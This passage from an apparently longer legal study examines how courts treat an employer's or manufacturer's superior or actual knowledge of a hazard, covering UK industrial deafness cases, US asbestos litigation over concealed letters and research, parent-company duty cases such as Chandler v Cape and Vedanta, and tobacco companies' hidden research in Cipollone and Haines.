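Lord Mance said that somebody might perhaps have argued that the growing number of deafness claims Courtaulds faced in the early 1980s gave it special knowledge, but nobody had. He also thought the company's noise surveys were relevant to how quickly it should have acted. Even if Courtaulds had been entitled to rely on the Code for as long as everyone else, it already knew which workshops were above 85 decibels, so he would have given it no more than nine months and required full protection by the end of 1988, a year before other employers.

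### Lord Dyson: a company that has changed its mind

Lord Dyson would not interfere with the trial judge's ruling on Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. The average employer knew, or should have known, that there was some risk below 90 decibels, but officials regarded it as small enough to accept. The two large companies had gone further and decided that the 90-decibel limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Dyson considered this "sufficient to found liability." He saw them as responsible employers who were keeping their duty to their workers under review, not as employers with unusual social awareness. Even if they had shown such awareness, he could not see why it should give them a defense.

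Lord Dyson's reasoning fits his account of official codes. Following a code is often a defense, but no rule of law makes it one. A code may be too lax because interested parties lobbied for a low standard, because workers, unions, employers and legislators had all become resigned to the danger, or because the science has advanced. An employer that realizes its guidance is out of date can no longer rely on it. But Lord Dyson found none of these faults in the 1972 Code, and agreed that average employers could follow it until the late 1980s. This makes his position on the two companies harder to defend. If the Code was still a sound guide in 1983, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had only disagreed with it sooner than others, not discovered that it was out of date.

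He also wrote that the companies had reached their conclusion partly through "their own research into the problem." This overstates the evidence, since Courtaulds had measured the noise in its factories but had not assessed the risk to its workers, and Pretty Polly had copied a published table.

The Court of Appeal had tried to justify the same result differently. Lady Justice Smith said that by early 1983 Courtaulds could no longer have thought that any responsible body of opinion considered it acceptable to ignore the risk below 90 decibels. Lord Mance replied that if no responsible opinion supported the Code by then, no reasonable employer could have relied on it, whatever it knew. Her argument would have applied the earlier date to the whole industry, although she had accepted the later date for average employers.

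### Why the trial judge's dates survived

Lord Saville, the third judge in the majority, agreed with both Lord Mance and Lord Dyson in a single short paragraph. They had contradicted each other about Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, so his agreement did not settle the point. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented and would have dismissed the employers' appeals. Lord Mance therefore had at most two votes out of five, and he acknowledged that his view had no majority. The three judges in the majority did agree that Quantum was an average employer and that the Court of Appeal should not have changed Judge Inglis's dates, so the court restored those dates.

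This outcome was sensible given how the judges voted. Lord Dyson considered Courtaulds and Pretty Polly liable from 1985, and the dissenters would have held every employer in the industry liable well before then. Three of the five judges therefore thought the two companies were in breach by 1985, although they disagreed about why.

### The dissents

Lord Kerr thought ordinary employers had known enough since the 1970s, so he did not need a special category for well-informed ones. He left out the words about greater than average knowledge when he quoted Swanwick's test. In his view, an employer that relied on the Code had to take notice of everything in it, including the statement that some workers might be hurt below 90 decibels. Because the Code did not show how many workers this would affect or how badly, a careful employer would have looked out for better information, and by 1976 there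 were standards from which it could have estimated the number. The trial judge had found no evidence that cost was ever a good reason not to offer ear protectors.

Lord Kerr was particularly critical of the expert evidence about industry practice. An engineer called by Courtaulds had testified that until the late 1980s he invariably advised clients to work to 90 decibels. He conceded that this advice addressed how to comply with the Code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. Lord Kerr thought employers should have been asking how to avoid that harm.

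Lord Clarke found Lord Kerr's reasoning persuasive but did not need to reach a final view on negligence, because he would have decided the case under the Factories Act. He observed that the science had hardly changed since 1970 and that only opinions about acceptable risk had changed. Lord Mance said much the same about the science but concluded that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had learned nothing new, whereas Lord Clarke concluded that the whole industry should have acted sooner. The paradox disappears on the dissenters' approach, because a company would not have been better off employing no safety staff.

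### Whether an estimate from public data is fresh knowledge

Pretty Polly's table is a good test of Lord Mance's distinction. Every figure in it came from a published standard, so on a strict reading the company had learned nothing new. That reading is hard to reconcile with *Stokes*, where what the factory doctor knew was also in print but still gave his employer greater than average knowledge. The same could be true of Pretty Polly. An average employer knew at most that the Code did not remove all risk, while Butler knew that it left about one worker in ten with some hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels. One of the engineers at the trial had never come across anyone in industry using the equivalent British tables.

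Lord Mance's best answer is that no official body had approved the use of oil in *Stokes* without warnings or examinations. In *Baker*, expert committees had considered the same research on noise and still recommended 90 decibels. An employer that repeats the committees' calculation has no reason to think they overlooked something, even if it would have chosen a lower limit, unless its own records show more deafness than the tables predict. One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the company's information would have given the people who set the standard a reason to reconsider it. Butler's table would not have done so, but a run of unexpected injuries might.

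A company can also combine public and private data. Suppose a factory's own survey shows that 200 of its knitters have worked in 85 decibels for 20 years. The published figure of 6 percent then implies that about 12 of them have hearing damage. Only the company could have made that estimate, because nobody else had the survey or the employment records. The estimate should count as knowledge of a kind the average employer lacks, although it may not change what the employer has to do. If the committee that chose the limit had expected 6 percent of such workers to be affected, the company would have learned only that its factory was typical. An estimate of 40 would be far more serious, because it would suggest that the factory was much more dangerous than the committee had assumed.

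The Court of Appeal had already considered an internal estimate of this kind in *Harris v BRB (Residuary) Ltd & Anor* (2005), which concerned a train driver's hearing loss. In a June 1973 letter, a British Rail doctor wrote that, according to British and American studies, 6 to 8 percent of people exposed to 85 decibels for 30 to 35 years would develop impaired hearing. Thompsons' *Occupational deafness* adds that the Head of Acoustics recommended ear protection at that level in 1977, and that the company then debated the matter for ten years. The court held that an employer could owe a duty below 90 decibels and treated the company as aware of a real risk from 1973. That awareness thus came at least partly from published studies. In *Baker*, Lord Mance did not discuss the doctor's letter, but he criticized *Harris* because the judges had asked whether it was "just and equitable" to impose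 a duty instead of asking about recognized practice and greater knowledge.

### What remains unsettled in English law

Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, credits the Supreme Court with clarifying the standard of care and effectively ending claims for exposure between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1990. That is right for average employers, but it overlooks workers whose employers were in the same position as Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. Those workers can still claim for damage from 1985. O'Leary more accurately writes that employers can be liable earlier if they had an above-average "appreciation" of publicly available knowledge, depending on what they appreciated and when.

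How much appreciation is enough remains unclear. Lord Mance's distinction does not bind later courts because he had no majority for it, and Lord Dyson had no clear majority for the opposite view. A judge could follow either of them when an employer privately considers an official limit too high. The case is easier if the employer has injury records or test results that those who set the limit never saw, since even Lord Mance would count those as fresh knowledge.

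How long an employer has to act is also open to argument. Judge Inglis gave well-informed and average employers the same two years, but Lord Mance's remarks about Courtaulds suggest that a company that has already done the groundwork should act faster. O'Leary also asks whether an employer can be liable for vibration injuries when it has followed the official guidance. Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, likewise expect the decision to affect occupational illness claims generally.

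Claimants must prove that the employer had greater than average knowledge. St John's Buildings' *Briggs v RHM published* reports a later deafness case in which the claimant relied on Judge Inglis's ruling about well-informed employers. The claim failed on that point because there was no evidence that the defendants had such knowledge, when they might have acquired it, or what level of noise it concerned.

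## Asbestos companies' letters and medical records

American asbestos workers won their first major appeal by proving what manufacturers ought to have known, without any internal documents. A few years later, letters and medical reports emerged from the companies' files and allowed plaintiffs to prove what particular executives and doctors had known. Plaintiffs used this evidence mainly to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff.

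### *Borel* and the expert standard

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit quotes his testimony that he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the insulators told one another that it dissolved when it reached the lungs. In January 1969 doctors found he had asbestosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. He also developed mesothelioma and died before the trial.

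His widow continued the case against six manufacturers, which argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. They relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men in the survey had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes at least ten to appear. Irving Selikoff and his colleagues later examined members of an insulators' union in the New York area and found signs of the disease in almost half of them, and in over 90 percent of those with more than 40 years' experience.

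The court ruled that a manufacturer "is held to the knowledge and skill of an expert." It must keep up with the science, and courts presume that it knows what the science has established. It must also test its products, doing as much research as the danger warrants, and cannot rely on outsiders to warn of dangers. None of the six companies had ever tested how its products affected insulation workers. A defense medical expert conceded that the danger of asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s.

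The expert standard is a form of constructive knowledge, like the profession-or-trade principle in *Dakter*, so a plaintiff can satisfy it without internal documents. A company gains nothing by avoiding research, because the jury can consider what proper tests would have revealed. The Fifth Circuit used the manufacturer's "superior knowledge" to mean knowledge superior to the user's. To prove that a manufacturer knew more than other manufacturers, a plaintiff needs evidence about that particular company.

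The jury found four of the six companies negligent but none grossly negligent. It also found that Borel had been careless himself, so his widow's award of $79,436 rested on strict liability, under which a seller pays for harm from an unreasonably dangerous product without proof of negligence. This made little difference to the expert standard, because the court said that a claim about missing warnings requires, under either theory, a danger that the manufacturer knew about or could reasonably have foreseen.

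### The Sumner Simpson letters

Sumner Simpson ran Raybestos-Manhattan, a large asbestos manufacturer, from about 1930 until his death in the 1950s, and kept personal files in the company's vault. The Third Circuit's *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.* (1991) traces what happened to them. In 1969 his son William, who also became president, had the box of files moved to a closet in his office in Bridgeport, Connecticut. In 1974 the box went to the company's director of environmental affairs, who told William that the papers were relevant to asbestos disease. In 1977 the company gave the papers, about 6,000 in all, to its lawyers because a plaintiff had asked for documents in discovery.

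Plaintiffs relied most on three letters from 1935. On September 25, A. S. Rossiter, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos*, asked Simpson whether he would object to an article on his company's dust control. She reminded him that he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing about asbestosis, "for certain obvious reasons." On October 1, Simpson forwarded her letter to Vandiver Brown, the in-house lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company. He wrote that "the less said about asbestosis, the better off we are." Some courts quote this with "asbestos" in place of "asbestosis." Brown agreed two days later that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity." If the magazine did run an article, he wanted it to use American data, because he had heard from a Dr. Lanza that the disease was milder in North America than in England.

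The letters are good evidence of actual knowledge, since they show that senior people at two companies knew about asbestosis by 1935 and wanted the public to hear little about it. They would probably not count as "fresh knowledge" in Lord Mance's sense, because they contain no scientific discovery and medical journals had already described the disease for a decade.

One federal trial judge thought Simpson might have wanted silence about the British findings only until an American survey was finished. Simpson's letter does mention a survey, so it can be read this way on its own, but this reading fits the rest of the evidence less well. Rossiter described repeated requests for silence, and in 1941 Brown told Simpson he expected her to leave out a review of a book that apparently linked asbestos to lung disease. The minutes of a December 1933 meeting between the two companies record that "our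 past policy of keeping this matter confidential is to be pursued."

### The Saranac research

The companies also paid for research whose results they could keep to themselves. In November 1936, Brown set out the terms for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, directed by Dr. LeRoy Gardner. Johns-Manville, Raybestos-Manhattan and several other companies provided the money. The results would be their property, and they would decide whether, how far and in what form to publish them. Gardner had to submit any manuscript for approval. (Tobacco companies later went further and routed some of their research through lawyers.)

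In 1943 Gardner told Brown that 9 of 11 mice that had inhaled long asbestos fibers had developed lung tumors. Gardner did not consider this conclusive, because he had not designed the experiment to study cancer, and he wanted to investigate further. He died in 1946 before publishing the work.

His successors sent the sponsors a report dated September 30, 1948. Keasbey & Mattison, another asbestos manufacturer, thanked Brown for a copy of the report and of his comments on it in a confidential letter, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments* (1948), and accepted an invitation to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom on November 11. Around the time of that meeting, the sponsors decided that the published version should leave out references to cancer and tumors. Arthur Vorwald and two colleagues published the asbestosis experiments in 1951 without mentioning the tumors in the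 mice.

An experiment on eleven mice without a proper comparison group could not prove that asbestos causes cancer in people, and doctors had been publishing case reports of lung cancer in asbestosis patients since 1935. But the experiment was a warning about a fatal disease, and only the sponsors and the laboratory had the data. A prudent manufacturer would at least have paid to repeat it. The experiment is a much closer example of an unpublished finding, meaning a result held privately and absent from the public literature, than the 1935 letters are. The sponsors also could not argue that they had never seen what was cut, because they had made reading the manuscript first a condition of the research.

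### The X-rays that workers never heard about

Dr. Kenneth Smith joined Johns-Manville in 1944 and became medical director of its Canadian company. He testified that he regularly saw people with asbestosis from the start and often recommended moving them to jobs away from the dust. In 1949 he reported on X-rays of 708 men who worked for the company in Asbestos, Quebec. Seven had asbestosis, and the company had not told them. Smith explained that they were not yet disabled, that nothing could reverse the disease, and that if they did not know, they could live and work in peace and the company could benefit from their experience.

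At the time, doctors often kept bad news from patients, and Smith may have believed he was being kind. But his argument overlooked further exposure. The medical evidence in *Borel* showed that each exposure can add to the damage, so a man who knew about his X-ray could have asked to leave the dusty work while he was still fairly well. The silence also saved the company money if it delayed compensation claims.

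Charles Roemer, a former employee of the asbestos company Unarco, gave harsher testimony about Johns-Manville's motives. He described a meeting in the early 1940s with Vandiver Brown and his brother Lewis, Johns-Manville's president. According to the plaintiffs' law firm Baron & Budd, Roemer said that one of the Browns called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees that they had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether Brown would let such employees work until they dropped dead, and Brown replied, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." Roemer gave this account some 40 years later, so it is weaker evidence than the report Smith wrote at the time as Johns-Manville's doctor.

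In a 1976 deposition (testimony under oath before trial), Smith said that he had recommended a warning label in the early 1950s and that management had rejected it for business reasons. Johns-Manville first put a warning label on its products in 1964. The label advised workers to avoid breathing the dust. The Fifth Circuit called this advice "black humor" because insulators had no way of avoiding the dust.

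### What the documents changed in *Fischer*

James Fischer bagged, ground and mixed asbestos from 1938 to 1942 and again in 1945 at a New Jersey factory owned by a customer of Johns-Manville. He became ill in 1977, and a jury awarded him and his wife $91,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Johns-Manville had to pay $240,000 of the punitive damages, and another supplier, Bell Asbestos Mines, had to pay the rest.

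The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp* (1986) lists the evidence against Johns-Manville. The company admitted that by the early 1930s it knew of asbestosis among workers exposed to high levels of raw fiber. In November 1933 a committee of its board authorized the president to settle claims by former employees. The company also belonged to a research foundation that sent members digests of scientific articles, including 11 published between 1936 and 1941 about the dangers of asbestos to the lungs. The plaintiffs added the minutes of the 1933 meeting, the Simpson correspondence and Smith's testimony. The digests are useful because they make it likely that someone at the company read about the dangers, whereas a journal article, the ordinary proof of constructive knowledge, shows only that someone could have.

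The plaintiff did not need this evidence to recover the $91,000 in compensation. In an earlier asbestos case, the same court had ruled that a manufacturer facing strict liability could not defend itself by proving that the danger was scientifically undiscoverable when it sold the product. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1983) summarizes the ruling as imputing knowledge of the danger to the manufacturer regardless of the state of science. The court later rejected Johns-Manville's arguments that its actual knowledge was therefore irrelevant and that strict liability was incompatible with punishment. The plaintiff could recover compensation without proving what the company knew, then introduce the documents to show that it deserved punishment.

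For punitive damages, the manufacturer must have been aware of an unnecessary risk of injury, or culpably indifferent to it, and must have refused to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The court thought the evidence amply met this test because Johns-Manville had failed to warn users and taken steps to conceal the danger. It noted that the company might have protected its own employees to some extent but had apparently done nothing for people like Fischer, who worked for its customers.

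The judges also gave an economic reason for treating a manufacturer that knows of a danger differently from one that does not. Suppose a company knows that a product will injure 50 people and expects to pay each of them $100,000. It can raise the price to cover the $5 million and sell the product anyway. A manufacturer that discovers the danger only after selling the product has to pay the same compensation without having charged for it. If compensation were the only remedy, the company that knew would be better off, and punitive damages are meant to remove that advantage.

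The majority said that juries in future cases should consider how serious the hazard was, how aware of it the company was, how much it would have cost to reduce, and how long any cover-up lasted. Justice O'Hern agreed that Johns-Manville had shown conscious indifference to the worker's well-being, but he dissented because the jury in Fischer's case had not applied these principles to the claim for punitive damages. He also wanted a stricter standard of proof, a question the majority left for another case.

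### Rebutting ignorance in *Jackson*

In Mississippi, the documents helped establish liability as well. James Jackson worked at the Ingalls shipyard in Pascagoula from 1953 to 1971, and about seven years later he learned that he had asbestosis. Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan said they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that their products were a significant danger to shipyard workers. Mississippi law required manufacturers to warn only of dangers they knew or should have known about, so Jackson had to answer this defense, and he introduced the three letters from 1935 to do so.

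The companies objected that the letters concerned miners and factory workers who handled raw asbestos, and were written almost 20 years before Jackson started at the shipyard. The full Fifth Circuit (1985) rejected both arguments. If fibers harm one group of workers, they may well harm another, and a company that knew of a danger in 1935 probably still knew of it in 1953. The judges accepted that later research, such as the reassuring Navy survey, might have excused the companies from giving a warning, but left that question to the jury. This qualification is sensible, because a company's knowledge includes any good reasons it has to worry less.

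The jury awarded $391,500 in compensation and $625,000 in punitive damages, $500,000 of it against Johns-Manville. The Fifth Circuit upheld the whole award in *Jackson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1986). It pointed to the Simpson letters, to an apparent Johns-Manville policy of not telling workers that they had asbestosis, and to evidence that asbestos companies had directed their doctors not to take part in programs studying the link between asbestos and lung disease. The jury could have regarded any of these as reckless indifference.

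The strongest argument against the award was that punitive damages paid to early plaintiffs might leave less money to compensate later ones. By 1986 Johns-Manville faced more than 11,000 suits and was in bankruptcy proceedings. The federal government supported the companies' argument, although it conceded that their conduct would otherwise clearly have justified the award. The court replied that the argument would protect a defendant because it had injured so many people. It added that the companies had given the jury no evidence of financial trouble.

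The concern about later victims eventually prevailed in much of the federal system. In 1991 Judge Charles Weiner, who managed the consolidated federal asbestos cases, began separating punitive claims and holding them back while the compensation claims went ahead. *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation* (Behrens and Silverman, 2011) defends this practice as a way to preserve money for the sick. Because of the practice, evidence of actual knowledge helped plaintiffs in those cases less than *Fischer* and *Jackson* suggest.

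### Getting one company's letters admitted against another

Courts disagreed for years about whether juries should see the Simpson papers. In *Hansen v. Johns-Manville Products Corporation*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 1984, Johns-Manville raised the usual objections that the papers were unauthenticated, irrelevant, and hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements used to prove that what they assert is true. A three-judge panel had recently excluded three of the letters in *Jackson*, a ruling the full court later reversed.

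Several trial judges in Pennsylvania and Delaware also excluded the papers. In *Threadgill*, the family of a man who had died of mesothelioma sued a fund that paid claims against Johns-Manville. The judge excluded the papers without looking at them because a colleague had excluded them in another case, and the jury found for the fund. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial because one judge's ruling on evidence does not bind another in the same district, and because the earlier judge had been wrong about authenticity.

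A company's own statements are generally admissible against it despite a hearsay objection, so plaintiffs could use Brown's letter against Johns-Manville. They could use Simpson's letter to show what Brown had been told, whether or not Simpson was right. Plaintiffs also relied on an exception for documents at least 20 years old. Rule-makers have since limited that exception to documents written before 1998, as Proskauer's *Ancient ESI* (2018) explains. According to *Amending the Ancient Documents Hearsay Exception*, the committee behind the change thought it would exclude little reliable evidence, since other exceptions, such as the one for business records, would still be available.

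The 1935 letters are good evidence against both Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville because Brown received one and answered it. They are much weaker evidence against a company that neither wrote nor received them, since they don't show what that company knew. H.K. Porter, a third manufacturer, was tried with the other two in *Jackson*, and the jury found it not liable. The other defendants argued that this proved the letters had unfairly prejudiced the jury against them, but the Fifth Circuit rejected the argument.

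Another jury drew similar distinctions in a 1984 Texas trial of ten asbestos manufacturers, according to NCJRS (1987), a US Justice Department library service, which summarized interviews with the jurors. The jury awarded four plaintiffs $3.9 million in compensation but imposed its $4 million in punitive damages on only four of the ten companies. A plaintiff suing a company outside the correspondence can try to prove a conspiracy or find a document showing that the company received the same information. One example is the Keasbey & Mattison letter, which shows that the company had a copy of the unpublished Saranac report. Otherwise the plaintiff has to rely on the expert standard in *Borel*.

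### *Chandler v Cape*: a parent company's knowledge

A parent company and its subsidiary are legally separate, so the parent is not normally responsible for how the subsidiary treats its workers. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that the parent's superior knowledge could help establish that it owed those workers a duty of its own.

David Chandler worked for Cape Building Products in Uxbridge, near London, for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962. He mostly loaded bricks outdoors, but dust blew out of an open-sided factory on the same site that made asbestos boards. He learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. By then his employer no longer existed and had no insurance covering the claim, so he sued its parent company, Cape plc.

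Cape plc had been in the asbestos business for decades and employed a group medical adviser who was researching the link between asbestos dust and asbestosis. It also knew how the Uxbridge factory operated. Lady Justice Arden held that a parent may be responsible for the health and safety of a subsidiary's employees in circumstances that include the following four:

1. The two businesses are the same in a relevant respect.
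2. The parent has, or ought to have, superior knowledge of some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry.
3. The parent knew, or ought to have known, that the subsidiary's system of work was unsafe.
4. The parent knew, or ought to have foreseen, that the subsidiary or its employees would rely on it to use its superior knowledge to protect them.

A parent can satisfy the fourth condition by regularly intervening in other parts of its subsidiary's business, such as production or funding, even if it has not intervened in the subsidiary's safety policies. Cape met all four conditions, and the court held that it should have either advised the subsidiary on what steps to take or made sure that the subsidiary took them.

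In *Stokes*, the factory doctor's knowledge counted as his employer's. An employer always owes its workers a duty of care, so the knowledge affected only whether the company had breached that duty. Chandler worked for a subsidiary of Cape plc, so he had to establish that Cape plc owed him a duty at all. Arden firmly denied that she was disregarding the separation between the companies. Cape plc was liable for its own failure to use what it knew, not for its subsidiary's negligence.

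The Court of Appeal set a limit two years later in *Thompson v Renwick Group*. A worker had handled asbestos at a haulage company whose parent did little more than hold shares, though it had appointed a director with responsibility for health and safety at the subsidiary. The court held that the parent owed the worker no duty, partly because nothing suggested that it knew more about the danger than the subsidiary did.

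### How *Vedanta* recast the test

Lawyers began to treat Arden's four circumstances as a checklist. The UK Supreme Court corrected this in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), a claim by about 1,800 Zambian villagers who said a copper mine had polluted their water and land. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Vedanta, a company based in Britain. Vedanta said the villagers had no arguable claim that it owed them a duty, and that the case should not go ahead in England.

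Lord Briggs held that the liability of parent companies is not a special category of negligence. Arden's circumstances are only examples of when a duty may arise. Whether one does depends on how far, and in what way, the parent took over, supervised or advised on the relevant part of the subsidiary's business. Vedanta had accepted responsibility for environmental standards across the group in published material, and there was evidence that it had trained and monitored the subsidiary's staff. The court allowed the claim to proceed, and the parties settled in 2021 before trial. The Supreme Court repeated in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021) that there is no separate test for parent companies.

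Superior knowledge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a parent company to owe a duty of care. A parent with no particular expertise can owe one if it takes charge of safety at a subsidiary, but it does not owe one merely because its scientists know of a danger. The knowledge still matters, because a parent that gives its subsidiary safety advice while withholding what its own scientists have found will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Lord Briggs added that a parent may owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it does not.

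## Tobacco companies' unpublished research

Cigarette companies spent decades studying what their product does to people, and millions of pages of their files eventually became public through litigation. The files document the companies' actual knowledge in more detail than the asbestos letters do. But most of the liability that followed was for lying about the danger, so the cases are less useful for judging what a careful company with the same knowledge should have done.

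### Public statements and private documents

On January 4, 1954, the tobacco industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. According to *TIRC Announced*, a page from the industry's archives, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. Experiments on mice had recently linked tobacco to cancer. In the statement, which PBS reproduces, the companies replied that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health and promised to pay for research through a new body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

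In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research literature for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by lawyers who sued the industry on behalf of Minnesota, quotes his survey. It also describes a 1958 tour of the American industry by three British scientists, who reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

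These documents prove that people inside the industry accepted the link between smoking and cancer, but not that they knew more than outsiders. Teague was summarizing other people's studies, and in 1964 the Surgeon General announced that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The companies had a greater advantage in knowledge about nicotine and low-tar cigarettes.

In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential memorandum that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) quotes the memorandum and a trial judge's finding that the companies recognized nicotine as addictive decades before the scientific community did. The Surgeon General did not conclude that nicotine was addictive until 1988. In 1994 an official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, appeared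 on television and still compared smokers to "chocoholics."

Low-tar cigarettes are the clearest case of superior knowledge. Smokers who switch to them tend to make up for the missing nicotine by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes, mostly without realizing it, which researchers call compensation. For example, a smoker might switch from a brand rated at 1 milligram of nicotine and 14 milligrams of tar to one rated at half as much of each. If she draws in twice as much smoke to get her usual nicotine, she also gets the original 14 milligrams of tar.

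A 1978 memorandum at British American Tobacco acknowledged that most habitual smokers compensate for the reduced nicotine in low-tar cigarettes. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that the industry understood compensation better than outside scientists, including the government's, and kept the knowledge to itself. Meanwhile, the companies promoted low-tar brands to worried smokers as less harmful.

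The companies also stopped some experiments. In 1997 Mark Gehan, a Minnesota court's special master, reviewed the evidence in a dispute over privileged documents. His *Report of Special Master* describes a 1970 memorandum in which a British American Tobacco scientist wrote of a tacit agreement among the American companies not to do biological research in-house. According to the memorandum, when Philip Morris learned that Reynolds was doing some, its president complained to Reynolds's president, and Reynolds suddenly closed its biological section. The memorandum is a competitor's account, but in 1968 a Philip Morris research director had mentioned a "gentlemans agreement" of the same kind.

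Philip Morris closed one of its laboratories in 1984. Victor DeNoble, who had worked there, told Congress in 1994 that he and a colleague had found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, behavior that suggests a drug is addictive. He said the company had made them withdraw a paper on the finding. Under the expert standard in *Borel*, stopping research does not protect a company from a negligence claim.

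### How lawyers came to direct research

In 1970 David Hardy, a lawyer whose firm defended the tobacco companies for many years, warned Brown & Williamson that evidence of a company's "actual knowledge" that smoking was dangerous would greatly help a plaintiff. Hardy thought it would substantially prove a claim for compensation and could also support punitive damages.

Putting lawyers in charge of research was one way to keep it from plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the related work-product rule protects material prepared for litigation. Sending a lawyer a copy of a laboratory report does not make the report privileged, but a company has a better argument for withholding a study that its lawyers commissioned to prepare an expert witness.

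Besides its public grants, the Council for Tobacco Research had a program of "special projects," which industry lawyers helped choose and monitor. The companies said its purpose was to find witnesses and evidence for lawsuits and congressional hearings. In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin (1992) quotes notes of a 1981 meeting at which a lawyer explained that a proposal became a Council special project if the Council's scientific director liked it, and a lawyers' project if he did not. The lawyer said of some of this research, "We did not want it out in the open."

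Scientists noticed that lawyers were in charge. Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the scientific advisory board of the Council for Tobacco Research, suggested in 1978 that the organization be renamed the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research. The next year a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed that British American Tobacco send over its scientific documents without trying to separate those connected with litigation from the rest.

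The companies could point to a good deal of real science in their defense. By 1996 the Council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 independent scientists, three of whom have won Nobel prizes. Their work led to about 6,100 publications, and some of it linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema. Gehan's report records no evidence that the Council ever stopped a grant holder from publishing. This is good evidence against the charge that the whole grant program was a sham, but it does not explain the special projects or the agreement to avoid in-house biology.

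### The *Cipollone* verdict

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942, sued three tobacco companies with her husband in 1983, and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her first brand was Chesterfield, which Liggett made. Judge Becker (1990), in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, describes the advertisements of the time, including one from about 1952 that told readers to "PLAY SAFE" and smoke Chesterfields. The plaintiffs also had internal documents. *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a history of the case, quotes a 1961 Liggett report that described certain cigarette ingredients as cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous.

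Judge Sarokin ruled that the evidence allowed the jury to find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue*. In June 1988 the jury found neither fraud nor conspiracy, but it found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when federal law began to require warnings on packs, and that the lack of a warning contributed to Mrs. Cipollone's death.

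This finding brought the family no damages because the jury held Mrs. Cipollone 80 percent responsible, and New Jersey law barred recovery by anyone more than half to blame. The jury did award her husband $400,000 for breach of express warranty, because Liggett's advertising had in effect promised that its cigarettes were safe. This was the first time a plaintiff had won damages from a tobacco company, according to Darnell and Nadler's *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial*.

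The Third Circuit set aside both parts of the verdict in 1990. On the warranty claim, it held that Liggett should have had the chance to prove that Mrs. Cipollone disbelieved the advertisements. On the warning claim, the jury had counted her smoking after 1965 against her, although a federal labeling law prevented it from considering what the companies did in those years. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked many claims about inadequate warnings after 1969, but did not rule out claims of fraud, conspiracy and breach of express warranty. The family dropped the case that November.

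The warning claim is the claim in *Cipollone* closest to negligence, although the plaintiffs also pleaded it as strict liability and the appeal court described the verdict that way. The court confirmed that New Jersey law required Liggett to do research and to disclose any significant dangers it discovered. This is useful to plaintiffs who have evidence of an unpublished finding, but the court also ordered a new trial, which never took place.

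### *Haines* and the crime-fraud exception

Sommers mentioned the special projects under cross-examination in *Cipollone*, and the plaintiff's lawyer pursued them in *Haines*, a suit over the death of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years. The companies withheld about 1,500 documents as privileged. The plaintiff in *Haines* relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

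The exception requires evidence that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it consulted the lawyer, or committed one after getting the advice. It also requires evidence that the lawyer's help furthered the wrongdoing or was closely related to it. The evidence must be enough to support a finding, but the plaintiff need not prove the fraud at this stage. The exception depends on the client's intention, so the lawyer may be innocent.

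Sarokin read some of the documents in private and ruled that the exception applied. In his view, the companies had told the public that the Council was independent and would disclose its findings, while their lawyers steered unwelcome research into a secret program. He added that the *Cipollone* jury might well have decided the fraud and conspiracy claims differently if it had known this.

His opinion also called the industry "the king of concealment and disinformation." According to OpenJurist's *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc*, the companies complained to the Third Circuit that he did not appear impartial, and in September 1992 the court canceled his order and gave the case to another judge. It held that he should not have relied on evidence from *Cipollone* that was outside the record, and that the companies had a right to be heard before they lost the privilege.

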